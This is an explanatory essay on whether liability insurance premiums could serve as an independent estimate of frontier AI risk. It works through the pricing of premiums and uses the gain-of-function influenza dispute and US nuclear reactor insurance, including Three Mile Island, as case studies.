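# Insurance premiums as an independent estimate of frontier AI risk

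## What a premium contains and why it might reveal risk

An insurance premium is the price of an insurance policy, usually for one year. To set it, an insurer has to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low. Some writers on AI policy want to use premiums to check the safety claims of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If such a company bought liability insurance, which pays for harm it does to others, the premium would be a second estimate of the danger, from a party with its own money at risk. Insurers have already priced nuclear accidents, asbestos disease, terrorism, hurricanes and cyberattacks, so the idea can be judged against their record.

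The main estimates of frontier AI risk currently come from the developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and stated its findings in words rather than numbers. The report rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low", and severe and pervasive unknown misalignment as "very unlikely". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" in February to "low", and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. An outsider cannot tell whether the danger doubled or rose a hundredfold, whereas a premium, whatever its faults, is a number. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not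 make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control.

Developers also have reasons to report a low figure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest, in which the company that judges whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability and speed, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. It also doubts that developers can fully foresee the outside effects of what they build, and warns of groupthink in close teams. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) takes a milder view, arguing that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because California's SB 53 makes them publish how they assess and mitigate risks from their internal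 use of AI. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from that use. These requirements probably do more to prevent false statements than overly optimistic ones, which seem the more likely problem.

Most of the evidence is held by the companies themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its top-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but readers still have to take the conclusions on trust. In a companion piece,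 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from the company's internal report in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, but did neither. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies the depth of access for outside assessors as a central difficulty of the field.

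An insurer would need the same access and could hire the same experts, but it would lose money if it misjudged the risk. Weil (2026), a law professor who argues for compulsory cover in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, writes that an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. He contrasts this with an auditor whom the developer picks and pays. Credit-rating agencies worked on those terms before the 2008 financial crisis, and issuers of securities shopped among them for the highest rating. An insurer can lose money for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching after the contract is signed. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. They needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when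 buildings burned.

This argument is stronger for overcharging than for undercharging. An insurer that charges too much loses customers at the next renewal, provided they can go elsewhere or do without, but one that charges too little is penalized only when a loss occurs. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year and an insurer believes it is 0.2 percent. The insurer expects a 98 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, when the real chance is 90 percent. So nine times in ten, an insurer that has underestimated the risk fivefold will profit for a decade without discovering its mistake. Its managers may even know that the price is too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study by a researcher at an AI insurance firm, reports that critics of insurers as private regulators have found cases of insurers underpricing risk to capture market share.

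Competition adds another bias, the winner's curse. If ten insurers study the same risk and their estimates scatter evenly around the truth, the customer will buy from the cheapest, which is probably the one that underestimated the risk most. Experienced insurers add a margin to their quotes to correct for this, but the right margin depends on how widely the estimates scatter, which no insurer can observe directly. The market price can therefore end up above or below what the average estimate would justify.

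### The price of a laboratory pandemic

Biosecurity researchers had the idea of using premiums to estimate risk some years earlier, during a dispute over influenza research. In 2012, research groups published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Critics of such "gain-of-function" work, which gives a pathogen new abilities in order to study them, feared that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent. In 2014, the United States government stopped funding new experiments of this kind while it weighed the risks.

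In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and estimated the risk of a pandemic. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. Simple models of disease spread gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of creating a pandemic each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so the top of the range is 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

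Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had carried out one of the H5N1 experiments, redid the calculation for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015). None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided by ten for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, then took off 65 percent for vaccination and 80 percent of the remainder for prompt antiviral treatment. For onward spread, he accepted the range of 5 to 60 percent and divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He calculated that, for the ten people with access to the facility, an infection that spread to anyone else would happen "far less frequently than once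 every 33 billion years".

Fouchier's figure is equivalent to a chance of at most 3 in 100 billion per laboratory per year, compared with the critics' 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier's figure covers any onward spread, so his implied chance of a pandemic must be lower still.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of ten arbitrary, and Fouchier had conceded that he did not know its true size. They also argued that the recorded infection rate already reflected workers with vaccines and treatment, so he had counted the same protection twice. Their best objection was that he had multiplied the benefits of antivirals and quarantine as though they were independent. Both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so if nobody does, both fail. The critics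 seem to have been right on this point, which makes the figure of 33 billion years very hard to defend. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent, and his opponents had publicly backed the moratorium. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves asked for assessors without a clear personal stake in the outcome.

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed pricing the risk that research poses to the public and adding that price to the cost of each grant. They reasoned that funders cannot quantify the benefits of research but routinely weigh uncertain benefits against known costs, so a project could go through ordinary review if its cost included the price of its risk. The state could commission an assessment to set the price, or the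 law could require laboratories to buy liability insurance. With insurance, insurers would have a profit motive to estimate the risk accurately, and politics would have less influence on the estimate.

The government had already hired an independent assessor, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which had no laboratory to defend. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon's study put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from this research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent, a fiftyfold range. Using an independent assessor removes at least some bias, but it doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

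An insurer's quote might not have settled the dispute between Fouchier and his critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby, because a premium covers more than expected claims. Suppose a policy pays up to 10 billion dollars, a figure chosen for illustration, and any pandemic would use up all of it. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers, the insurer should expect to pay between 1 million and 10 million dollars per laboratory per year. On Fouchier's, it should expect to pay about 30 cents. A quote of 5 million dollars would not prove the critics right, because the insurer must also keep money ready for the claim. If it set aside 100 million dollars, only 1 percent of the limit, and its investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, that alone would cost 5 million dollars a year, even if the insurer agreed with all of Fouchier's assumptions.

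### From expected loss to price

A premium consists of the expected loss plus an amount called the loading. The expected loss is the average payout the insurer foresees, which the insurer calculates by weighting each possible payout by its probability. The loading is everything charged on top of that.

For rare disasters, the cost of capital is often the largest part of the loading. A car insurer with a million customers can pay most of this year's claims out of this year's premiums, but a claim for a single improbable catastrophe may be a hundred times the premium. The catastrophe insurer therefore has to hold capital in reserve, and the investors who supply it want a return for the chance of losing it. That return depends on what else they could do with the money and on whether the loss would coincide with others in the insurer's portfolio. Risks whose losses tend to coincide with the rest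 of the portfolio also require more capital.

Insurers also charge for ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. If an insurer has a thousand similar policies and knows that each has a 1 percent chance of a claim this year, it can plan for about ten claims, give or take a few, as long as claims are independent. A second insurer with as many policies might think the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. It also expects ten claims on average, but it faces a year with either about one or about nineteen. Selling more policies doesn't help, because a wrong estimate is wrong for all of them. The second insurer will therefore hold more capital and charge more for the same expected loss. Weil welcomes such a surcharge for AI as a tax on opacity, because a developer could lower it by making its systems easier to evaluate. That may well be a good incentive,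 but the surcharge makes the premium harder to interpret, since a high price can mean either that the insurer has found danger or that it has found very little evidence of any kind.

The remaining loading covers expenses (brokers, lawyers, engineers, claims staff) and any profit beyond the return the insurer's investors require. Expenses vary little with the danger, and that profit depends on how many insurers compete for the business.

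A company seldom covers a large liability with a single policy. Every policy has a limit, the most it will pay, and big buyers stack policies into layers. Suppose a company bears the first 10 million dollars of any loss and buys three layers of 100 million each above that. After a loss of 150 million, the company pays 10 million, the bottom layer pays 100 million, the middle layer pays 40 million and the top layer pays nothing. Different insurers may sell different layers, and the seller of a high excess layer faces a different risk from the seller at the bottom, because the high layer pays only after very large losses have exhausted the cover below it.

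Those insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, so part of what the customer pays is the price that reinsurers set. Insurers and reinsurers together supply the market's capacity, the amount of cover that insurers are able and willing to sell against a given risk. Capacity can shrink for reasons unrelated to the customer. If a bad hurricane season depletes reinsurers' capital, a chemical company may pay more for the same policy on the same plant.

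### A worked example

The expected loss of a layer follows from a short formula. Let *X* be the company's total loss in the year, and let the layer start at *a* and have the limit *l*, so that it pays for losses between *a* and *a + l*. Then

$$
E[\text{layer loss}] = \int_{a}^{a+l} P(X > x)\,dx .
$$

This follows from dividing the layer into single dollars. The insurer pays the dollar at height *x* only if the total loss exceeds *x*, so the expected cost of that dollar is the probability of a loss greater than *x*, which actuaries call the exceedance probability. Adding these expected costs from the bottom of the layer to the top gives the integral.

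For example, an insurance layer might cover 100 million dollars of losses, with a 1.2 percent chance each year that losses pass the bottom of the layer and a 0.8 percent chance that they pass the top. The exceedance probability cannot rise as the loss gets larger, so the layer's expected annual loss must be between 0.8 million and 1.2 million dollars. If the exceedance curve is close to a straight line between those two points, the expected loss is about 1 million dollars, which is the average of the two probabilities times 100 million. If the insurer then sells the layer for 4 million dollars, the rate on line, which is the premium divided by the limit, is 4 percent. The expected loss accounts for about 1 million dollars of that premium, and loading makes up the other three quarters.

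An outsider who sees only the 4 percent cannot work out any of this. The table shows three hypothetical insurers that sell a layer of that size for the same price.

| Millions of dollars | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of capital | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Charge for ambiguity | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expenses | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Profit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
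| Premium | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Insurer B thinks the layer is five times as dangerous as insurer C does. B may have cheap capital, or it may be eager for business. An outsider also can't apply a standard discount, such as dividing every rate on line by four, because the ratio of price to expected loss varies between markets and over time. This variation can be measured using catastrophe bond prices.

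A premium still puts a ceiling on the insurer's own estimate of risk. If the insurer is not selling at a loss, its expected loss cannot exceed the premium. If the premium is 4 percent of the layer's limit, the insurer must therefore believe that the chance of losses exhausting the layer is at most 4 percent. A ceiling from a second party is useful to someone worried that developers understate their risk, as long as the insurer is neither careless nor underpricing to gain market share. Comparing quotes may reveal more than looking at one alone. If an insurer quotes 4 percent to one developer and 8 percent to another in the same month for similar layers, its capital costs and appetite for business are presumably about the same in both quotes, so a good part of the gap should come from what it thinks of the two companies. Even then, the gap might reflect ambiguity if one developer had shown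 the insurer less.

The ceiling is less useful for higher layers of coverage. Suppose losses have a 0.05 percent chance of reaching another layer of 100 million dollars, and use all of it when they do. The expected loss is 50,000 dollars. If the loading stayed at 3 million, the premium would be 3.05 million, and doubling the probability would raise it by less than 2 percent. In the first layer, doubling the probability would have raised the premium by 25 percent, from 4 million to 5 million. Insurers do not keep the loading fixed in this way, but the share of the premium that depends on a disaster's probability does shrink as the disaster becomes rarer.

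### Four tests

The history of insurance can show how much these difficulties matter in practice, and four questions make the cases comparable.

To estimate risk, an insurer needs a record of losses, a model it has reason to trust, or the right to inspect. For the influenza experiments, the record was four infections. Even Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who are founders of an AI insurance company and a consultant to it, concede in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that sophisticated risk modelling for frontier systems is missing. An insurer without such modelling can still set a price by adding a wide margin to a guess, but the premium will then mainly reflect that margin.

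A useful premium rises when the risk grows and otherwise stays the same. But insurers' capital, competition and promises of public money can all change a premium when the risk hasn't changed. They can also keep it steady while the risk grows, which would be worse for anyone relying on it as a warning.

A premium reflects the tail, the region of very rare and very large losses, only up to the top of the highest layer, where the integral stops. Beyond that point, the premium is the same whether the worst case costs a billion dollars or a trillion. Weil, who favours the idea, accepts this limit. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars, and grants that no private pool of capital could cover such a sum. An insurer facing a catastrophe of that size is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, and has no more at stake in the extreme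 case than a paid auditor would. On his account, the premium is a reliable signal only where the insurer's capital is exposed.

A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes, which can be far less than the harm done. Farquhar and colleagues saw that insurance would cope badly with deliberate misuse, since a court would struggle to hold a laboratory liable for what a terrorist learned from its published work. Accidents can also cause harm for which nobody is held liable. They give the example of the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, which began with badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. An insurer who had foreseen every detail of that outbreak could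 correctly have priced the liability cover at next to nothing.

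## Nuclear power: reading accident risk from insurance prices

American insurers have sold liability cover to nuclear reactor operators since 1958, and economists have tried several times to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the premiums. Reactors suit this method fairly well. A single pool of insurers sells the cover and every operator has to carry it, so competition distorts the price less than usual. The law also doesn't require victims of a severe reactor accident to prove fault, which removes part of the difficulty that the Pirbright outbreak exposed. What the insurer owes should therefore track the harm quite closely, up to the policy's limit.

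In the 1950s, no insurer wanted to cover a reactor alone. Insurers normally spread a risk over many similar customers and set the price from past claims. Nuclear power offered very few customers, no significant record of losses and a worst case without precedent, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Insurers therefore formed a pool in 1956, the forerunner of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). Each member takes a fixed share of the risk and owes only that share of a claim, even if another member fails to pay. The pool offered 60 million dollars of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than 15 million.

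That still left the utilities exposed to claims they could not pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which some writers on AI liability now want to copy, added a federal indemnity of up to 500 million dollars above the private cover. The Act also capped total liability for one accident at 560 million dollars, the sum of the private cover and the indemnity, so victims were not owed anything beyond that amount.

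In 1975, Congress began to replace the federal money with the industry's own. If an accident used up the private cover at one plant, the operators of all large reactors would share the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. These payments, due only after an accident, are called retrospective premiums. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the private cover of 160 million dollars and the promised payments together reached the old cap, which implies a payment of about 5 million dollars per reactor. The federal indemnity for large reactors lapsed. In 1988, Congress sharply raised the maximum payment per reactor, which lifted the cap to about 7 billion dollars.

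According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in July 2025, each site carries 500 million dollars of private cover. If damages exceed that, reactor owners owe up to about 158 million dollars per accident for each of 95 reactors, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent if the money runs short. The total comes to more than 16 billion dollars. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the upper layer as a self-insurance system for the industry. The Act runs until 31 December 2065.

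| Off-site damage from one accident | Who pays | What the operator pays beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 million dollars | ANI's member insurers | An annual premium that depends on the reactor and its site |
| From there to about 16 billion dollars | All reactor operators, in equal shares per reactor | A small flat charge per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress decides after the accident | Nothing |

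### Where the price depends on the danger

Only the price of the bottom layer varies by reactor. ANI's underwriters consider the reactor's type, use, size, containment, location and operating history. Size and location usually affect the premium most. Both mainly reflect how much damage an accident could do, so a large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in open country. Operating history better reflects how well the owner runs the plant. ANI compares each reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of the other reactors it insures, and raises or lowers the premium accordingly. The adjustments for individual plants would provide some evidence of relative risk, but the NRC publishes only average premiums.

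The absolute level of the premium is much harder to interpret. ANI has no credible loss record, and Arceneaux and colleagues, who rely heavily on ANI material, acknowledge that underwriting judgement is the predominant factor in the rates. The NRC gives an average premium for 2025 of about 1.1 million dollars for a site with one reactor. Dividing this by the policy limit of 500 million dollars gives a rate on line of 0.22 percent, so an insurer that expects to break even must think an accident large enough to exhaust the policy will happen at most once in about 450 years at that site. That ceiling is well above engineers' estimates. Horst's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (2006), cites a 1985 NRC estimate of 0.03 percent per reactor-year for a core melt of any kind, and many core melts would not exhaust the policy. The premium is therefore consistent with the engineers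 being right, but also with the danger being several times greater than they estimated.

ANI also adjusts its prices afterwards. It puts about three quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds the money for ten years and then refunds part of it, depending on the whole industry's claims. In 1989, policyholders paid 71 million dollars in premiums and eventually got back 11 million. In 2008, they paid 76 million and got back 53 million. The original premiums were similar, but the 1989 cover ended up costing more than two and a half times as much. Anyone who treats the original premium as the insurers' forecast therefore has to guess how much of it they expected to refund. Because refunds depend on everyone's claims, they also do little to distinguish a careful operator from a careless one.

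Most of those claims had little to do with catastrophes. From 1957 to 2018, ANI received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about 522 million dollars, including legal costs. Workers and neighbours brought most of the claims governed by the Act, typically over single exposures or legal releases of radiation during normal operation. The premium therefore covers routine lawsuits as well as the remote chance of a disaster. ANI collected some 2.5 billion dollars in premiums over roughly the same period, about five times what it paid out. This doesn't show that it charged too much, because a single accident that exhausted today's limit would nearly double the total paid over those six decades.

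For the upper layer, ANI charged a flat 30,000 dollars per reactor in 2019, regardless of the plant's record. The fee covered administration and ANI's promise to advance up to 30 million dollars for one accident if some operators failed to pay their assessments. Operators themselves bear the much larger exposure, a possible bill of 158 million dollars for somebody else's accident, and that exposure has no market price. Losses above the cap have no designated payer and no price.

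### What the insurers' caution proved

Critics of nuclear power thought insurers had judged reactors to be less safe than the industry claimed. They pointed out that insurers would not take part without a pool, a federal promise and a cap on liability, and that insurers excluded nuclear accidents from every ordinary property and liability policy, as they still do.

Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner in the early 1970s, used insurance prices to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. As Horst reconstructs the calculation, Denenberg started from a price of 1,000 dollars for each million dollars of cover and assumed that 58 percent of it was for expected losses. Dividing 580 dollars by a million gives about one accident in 1,700 reactor-years. Denenberg then assumed that an accident would cause 40 billion dollars of damage, close to the figure in a government study from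 the 1960s. Multiplying the damage by the accident rate gives an expected cost of about 23.5 million dollars per reactor per year.

If the 58 percent is right, 1 in 1,700 is both the highest chance the insurers could have assigned to an accident that exhausts the policy and the lowest chance they could have assigned to a claim of any size. These two probabilities are equal only if every accident exhausts the policy. Denenberg's multiplication requires the stronger assumption that every accident costs 40 billion dollars. If most claims were for a few million dollars, the same premium would imply more frequent accidents and far fewer catastrophes.

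The insurers' refusal to sell more cover is weaker evidence about the risk than their price. A company with limited capital will not risk all of it on one event, even a very unlikely one, and the pool's first offer was four times as large as anything insurers had sold to another industry. The later history also suggests that fear of accidents did not set the limit. In 2019 dollars, the pool offered $546 million in 1957 and $450 million in 2019. If the insurers' capacity had depended mainly on their estimate of the danger, it should have grown, because American reactors ran for thousands of reactor-years in between without exhausting a policy.

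The exclusions have a similar explanation. An insurer that has committed as much money as it can afford to the pool does not want to pay for the same accident again through thousands of home insurance policies. Arceneaux and colleagues report that insurers also value the cap on liability because it keeps suppliers from each demanding separate cover, which would increase the insurers' total claims from one accident. The insurers would have behaved in much the same way across a wide range of beliefs about the danger, so their behavior does not show that reactors were safe.

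Defenders of nuclear power preferred engineering estimates, especially the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the government. His team started with possible faults, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They estimated the chance of each failure from data on pumps, valves and operators, then multiplied the probabilities along each path to estimate how likely it was. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and found that most melts would do limited harm to the public.

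Such an estimate assumes that the engineers have thought of every important path and noticed where one cause could disable several safeguards at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby later criticized Fouchier's influenza calculation for making the same assumption. In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, though it was certain that the study had understated its margin of error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

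An insurer with a better accident record than the engineers had might have settled how likely an accident was, but ANI had no such record. Its caution was a sensible response to uncertainty, and critics who cited it as evidence of a high probability credited the insurers with knowledge they did not claim to have.

### Inferring the tail from a premium

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to calculate what the liability cap was worth to an operator by combining the premium with an engineering estimate. The cap is worth roughly what the operator would otherwise have to pay to insure damage above it. They therefore needed a curve giving the probability of every size of accident, including sizes that no insurer covered.

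They had two facts to fit it to. In the mid-1980s, operators paid about 400,000 dollars a year per reactor for 160 million dollars of cover. Dubin and Rothwell took off 30 percent for expenses and profit, which left an expected loss of 280,000 dollars. The NRC, for its part, had estimated that an accident causing 10 billion dollars of property damage off the site would happen with a probability of 0.00008 percent per reactor-year, or once in 1.25 million. With the damage *X* in millions of dollars and *f* as its probability density, the two conditions are

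$$
\int_{1}^{160} x f(x)\,dx + 160\,P(X > 160) = 0.28, \qquad P(X > 10{,}000) = 0.0000008 .
$$

The left-hand condition is the expected loss of the insured layer, leaving out accidents that do less than a million dollars of damage. This is how later authors wrote it, and the difference from Dubin and Rothwell's version turned out to matter. Two conditions can fix a curve with two unknown numbers, and Dubin and Rothwell chose the log-logistic curve:

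$$
P(X > x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a} x^{b}} .
$$

For large accidents, the probability falls in proportion to a power of the damage, and *b* sets how steeply. Once *a* and *b* are known, the expected damage between a cap *c* and the assumed worst case follows from the formula for a layer's expected loss:

$$
\text{value of the cap} = \int_{c}^{10{,}000} P(X > x)\,dx .
$$

Dubin and Rothwell valued the original cap of 560 million dollars at 60 million dollars per reactor-year, and the higher cap of 1988 at 22 million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected a mistake in these estimates in a comment published under the same title. The insurance policy pays the first 160 million dollars of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had read it as paying only for accidents whose total damage fell between 1 million and 160 million. On that reading, larger accidents cost the insurer nothing,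 so smaller ones have to account for the whole premium, and the fitted curve is too high. The correction cut the estimates to 13.3 million dollars for the original cap and 2.3 million for the higher one. The often-quoted factor of ten applies only to the second estimate, since the first fell by a factor of four and a half.

Horst found a second, much larger error in both papers, which had left a term out of the density function. The curve describes the logarithm of the damage, and converting it into a density per dollar requires multiplying by *b/x*. Without that term, the calculation gives far too much weight to large accidents, and the excess grows with the size of the accident. After restoring it, Horst valued the original cap at $33,000 per reactor-year and the higher one at about $3,000.

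Simple arithmetic supports Horst. With a cap of 560 million dollars and a worst case of 10 billion, the cap can save an operator at most 9.44 billion dollars per accident. For the cap to be worth 13.3 million dollars a year, accidents above it would have to happen at least once in about 700 reactor-years, even if each cost the full 10 billion. That is one every seven years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The original calculation assumed one such accident in 1.25 million reactor-years.

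A Canadian study seems to make the same error. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) applied the method to a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, whose operator paid 125,000 Canadian dollars a year for 75 million of cover. Assuming worst-case losses from 1 billion to 100 billion dollars, at odds of one in a million and one in 100,000, it valued the liability cap at between 0.67 million and 208 million dollars a year. The highest value would require accidents above the cap at least once in about 700 reactor-years, although its scenario assumes a worst-case accident only once in 100,000.

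The table compares the American estimates. They are in dollars of different years, but adjusting for inflation would change them little compared with the gaps between them.

| Estimate | Assumed worst case | Value of the original cap, per reactor-year | Value of a later, higher cap, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denenberg's odds and damage | 40 billion | 23.5 million | – |
| Dubin and Rothwell | 10 billion | 60 million | 22 million |
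| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | 10 billion | 13.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Horst, density corrected | 10 billion | 33,000 | 3,000 |
| Horst, revised model | 10 billion | 239,000 | 3,000 |
| Horst, revised model | 500 billion | 5.1 million | 3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | 500 billion | – | 600,000 |

Mistakes explain much of the spread in the upper rows, but Horst's last two rows differ only in the assumed cost of the worst accident. Both use Horst's revised model, which allows for ANI's refunds and sets a reactor's yearly chance of any accident above a million dollars at 0.057 percent. The corrected original had put that chance at 6.8 percent, or about seven such accidents a year in a fleet of 100 reactors, which is plainly wrong. When Horst raised the worst case from 10 billion to 500 billion dollars, the value of the original cap rose about twentyfold and that of the 1988 cap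 about a thousandfold, although the premium was 400,000 dollars in every run.

The premium for the first 160 million dollars of coverage can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it doesn't reflect damage above the policy's limit. The method's conclusions about catastrophes depend on the shape of the curve and the single engineering estimate at its far end. That estimate came from the NRC, so the method reproduces the regulator's own view of the part of the risk that matters most.

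In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the US Congressional Budget Office valued the liability cap without using premiums. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study and damage estimates from a Department of Energy report. It estimated that the cap, then about 10 billion dollars, was worth roughly 600,000 dollars per reactor-year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The published inputs do not produce that figure. An accident that costs 500 billion dollars and happens three times in 100 million years, as the office describes, has an expected cost of 15,000 dollars a year. The office warned against treating its result as precise, and it is probably an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

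Anthony Heyes later rejected the premium method, including his own use of it, in a 2002 article for the magazine Regulation. By then, campaigners, industry websites and congressional witnesses had cited the two estimates, and an expert had relied on Dubin and Rothwell's figure in a Canadian constitutional case. Heyes pointed out that the method assumes someone at the insurance company knows the true probabilities and has set premiums accordingly. "Of course, no such person exists," he wrote, describing the situation as "symmetric ignorance". His own guess for the value of the cap ran from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a sixtyfold range. His objection did not depend on the missing term, which Horst had not yet found.

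### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American power reactors had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by then, so at that rate the chance of at least one core melt was about 2.5 percent. The accident is evidence against the study's estimate, though it doesn't refute it.

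The insurance worked well. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, ANI's adjusters were ready to advance money for living expenses. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The litigation lasted until 2003, and the insurers paid about 71 million dollars, 42 million to claimants and 29 million in expenses. That was roughly half the 140 million dollars of cover then available, so the other operators never had to contribute.

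Operators paid about the same for each dollar of cover after the worst reactor accident in American history as they had before it. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the pool raised its limit from 140 million to 160 million dollars after the accident, and prices rose "only modestly". Total premiums across the industry rose 13 percent, from 20.3 million dollars in 1979 to 23.0 million in 1980, while the limit grew by 14 percent. Perhaps the insurers had already allowed for an accident of this kind, or perhaps they were relieved that it had cost them so little.

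Larger changes came in years without an American accident. Premiums rose by 69 percent between 1984 and 1987, with the limit unchanged at 160 million dollars. New reactors account for some of the increase, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster may have contributed. Personal injury lawsuits had also multiplied since Three Mile Island, and liability insurance of every kind was becoming scarce and expensive. ANI describes its market as stable through those years and independent of the underwriting cycle, which is fair for the supply of cover but harder to believe for the price. Between 1990 and 2000, premiums fell by 58 percent with the limit fixed at 200 million dollars. Safer operation may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the totals.

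The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had no visible effect on the premiums American nuclear operators paid, which were 90.1 million dollars in 2010, 90.2 million in 2011 and 89.1 million in 2012. The accident caused more than 200 billion dollars of damage, and one insurer left the American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) pool because of it. The insurers may have judged that Fukushima told them little about American plants. But even an insurer that had become much more worried about the size of the worst accident would have had no reason to charge more, because its policies paid at most 375 million dollars.

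The owner of Three Mile Island suffered its main loss on its own site, which liability insurance does not cover. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The NRC has since required every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is the only company that sells this insurance to American operators. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview of insurance requirements, explains that NEIL is a mutual, so its policyholders own it and any profit stays in the company or goes back to them.

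Joint ownership gave the operators a reason to watch one another. Each would help pay for another operator's ruined plant through NEIL, and for off-site damage beyond the private cover through the assessments Congress introduced in 1975. They also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the regulator against every reactor in the country. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect and grade plants.

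NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Its premiums therefore reflect what expert inspectors found inside the plant, and its policies cover the kind of loss that Three Mile Island caused. They are probably a better source of risk information than ANI's liability premiums. But outsiders can make little use of them, because INPO keeps its grades confidential so that plant staff will speak openly to the inspectors.

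Liability premiums are also not a fully independent estimate of reactor risk, because the reactor operators own NEIL, one of the companies that share the exposure. In 2019, ANI's members kept 66 percent of the exposure under each policy and passed 27 percent to NEIL and the rest to reinsurers around the world.

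## Asbestos: decades of cover sold too cheaply

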